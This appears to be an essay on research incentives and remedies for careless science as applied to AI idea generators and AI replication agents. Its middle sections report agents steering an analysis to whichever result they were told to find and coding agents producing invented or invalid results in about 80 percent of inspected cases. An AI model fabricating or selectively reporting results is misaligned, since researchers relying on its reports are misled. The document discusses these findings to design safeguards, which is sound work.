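Auditing should work better on a generator than on labs, since an audit that affects the reward changes the parameters behind all later ideas, without neighbouring labs having to hear about it and decide to improve. The developer can also keep applying the lesson, while a reformed lab has to survive against careless competitors. But audits in the simulation failed completely when labs started with efforts of 10 or 50, so it may be important to start auditing before careless habits are common.

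A simpler remedy, which some conferences have introduced, is to limit the number of papers per author. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) describes a limit of five submissions per author at STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference. ICLR allows 20 papers per author in 2027, and only one for authors who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. A limit protects careful labs only if it is low enough for them to reach it too. In the lab model, careful labs publish about eight papers in a lifetime and careless ones about 20. A lifetime limit of eight would therefore remove most of the difference, while a limit of 15 would still let careless labs publish almost twice as many papers as careful ones.

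GRPO already has such a limit, because the generator writes a fixed number of ideas for each prompt and earns nothing extra for writing more. Limits could still affect how people use the ideas. If researchers may submit only five papers, they may use a generator to write hundreds of proposals and submit the ones a reward model rates highest, which brings back the problem of the lucky tail.

### Replication by AI systems

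AI systems could make it practical to replicate far more than 1 or 2 percent of findings. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* proposes that AI agents focus on trying to refute claims, and describes a system called POPPER that does this with existing databases. POPPER designs a series of tests that could prove a hypothesis wrong and combines their results using a method that controls the false positive rate. In one comparison, it validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with PhD-level training, in a fraction of the time.

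The same paper shows how easily an agent's instructions, rather than the data, can determine the result of a replication. Two agents analysed the same US health survey using defensible methods. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and it found a small but highly significant association (p = 0.0006). The other was told to find no association, and it found none (p = 0.855). An agent rewarded for every successful refutation could therefore become as unreliable as one rewarded for positive results. Kohrt and colleagues found a related problem in the corrected lab model, where replications became careless because journals published them whatever their quality.

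One safeguard is to commit to an analysis in advance. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register the details of a study before running it, and that a market reward them for sharing negative results. Writing up a failed experiment takes an AI system very little effort, so developers could remove one of the main reasons scientists leave null results unpublished.

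Early evidence suggests that AI agents will report null results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents carried out two research projects, and a review of their code and records found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results. They started with more marketable claims but dropped them for negative findings. This surprised the researchers, and seven of 11 people asked had expected the agents to select favourable results. But two projects are a very small sample, and agents have done much worse in other tests. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced invented or invalid results in about 80 percent of the cases inspected. Replications by AI agents are therefore useful only if someone can check the code and logs behind them.

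Developers could also use several attempts at the same analysis as checks on each other during training, with a bonus when two of them agree. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard GRPO gives this bonus no weight in groups of two, a third of its proper weight in groups of four, and three-sevenths in groups of eight. With two attempts, both receive the same bonus, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. A corrected method, Team-GRPO, restores the full weight. Agreement would still be weak evidence, since copies of one model can make the same mistake.

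Training could also reward calibration, which means giving accurate probabilities. A generator could state how likely each finding is to replicate and lose points according to the square of its error. It would then do best, on average, by stating its true belief. This would discourage overclaiming but not careless work. In the audit example, 53 percent of careful findings and 28 percent of careless ones replicate. A generator that reported these probabilities would have an average squared error of 0.25 for careful findings and 0.20 for careless ones, because findings that usually fail are easier to predict than findings that replicate about half the time. A calibration reward would therefore have to be used alongside a reward for reliable findings.

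### Who can change the rules?

For real labs, the most important remedies depend on the institutions that find it hardest to change. A university that stops counting publications may lose grants or prestige to those that continue, and its students will still have to apply for jobs elsewhere. Smaldino and colleagues chose to study journals and funders because these institutions can act sooner, and a funder can change its criteria without anyone else's agreement. But the researchers warn that if labs' methods stay poor, a disruption to journals' or funders' standards could bring bad research back quickly.

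AI developers can make a similar mistake if they only filter what a generator produces. Unsupported claims would return as soon as someone used the model without the filter. Developers can avoid this by making the same check part of the reward. They control both the filter and the training, whereas journals don't control hiring.

Central control makes any remedy easier to apply, including a wrong one. If a funder adopts a poor measure of rigour, labs with other funders can continue as before, and researchers can compare the results. If the developer of a widely used generator adopts one, every lab that relies on it may get worse ideas after the next update. The developer can reduce this risk by training a separate copy with the new reward, testing its ideas against those of the old version, and giving it to only some users at first. This recreates some of the variety that exists among separate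 labs without anyone planning it.

Developers may also face a coordination problem. If customers choose generators by how many publishable ideas they supply, a company that rewards null results and cautious claims could lose business to one that doesn't. The company could change its training reward in an afternoon, but whether it could afford to keep the change would depend on what universities, journals and funders reward.
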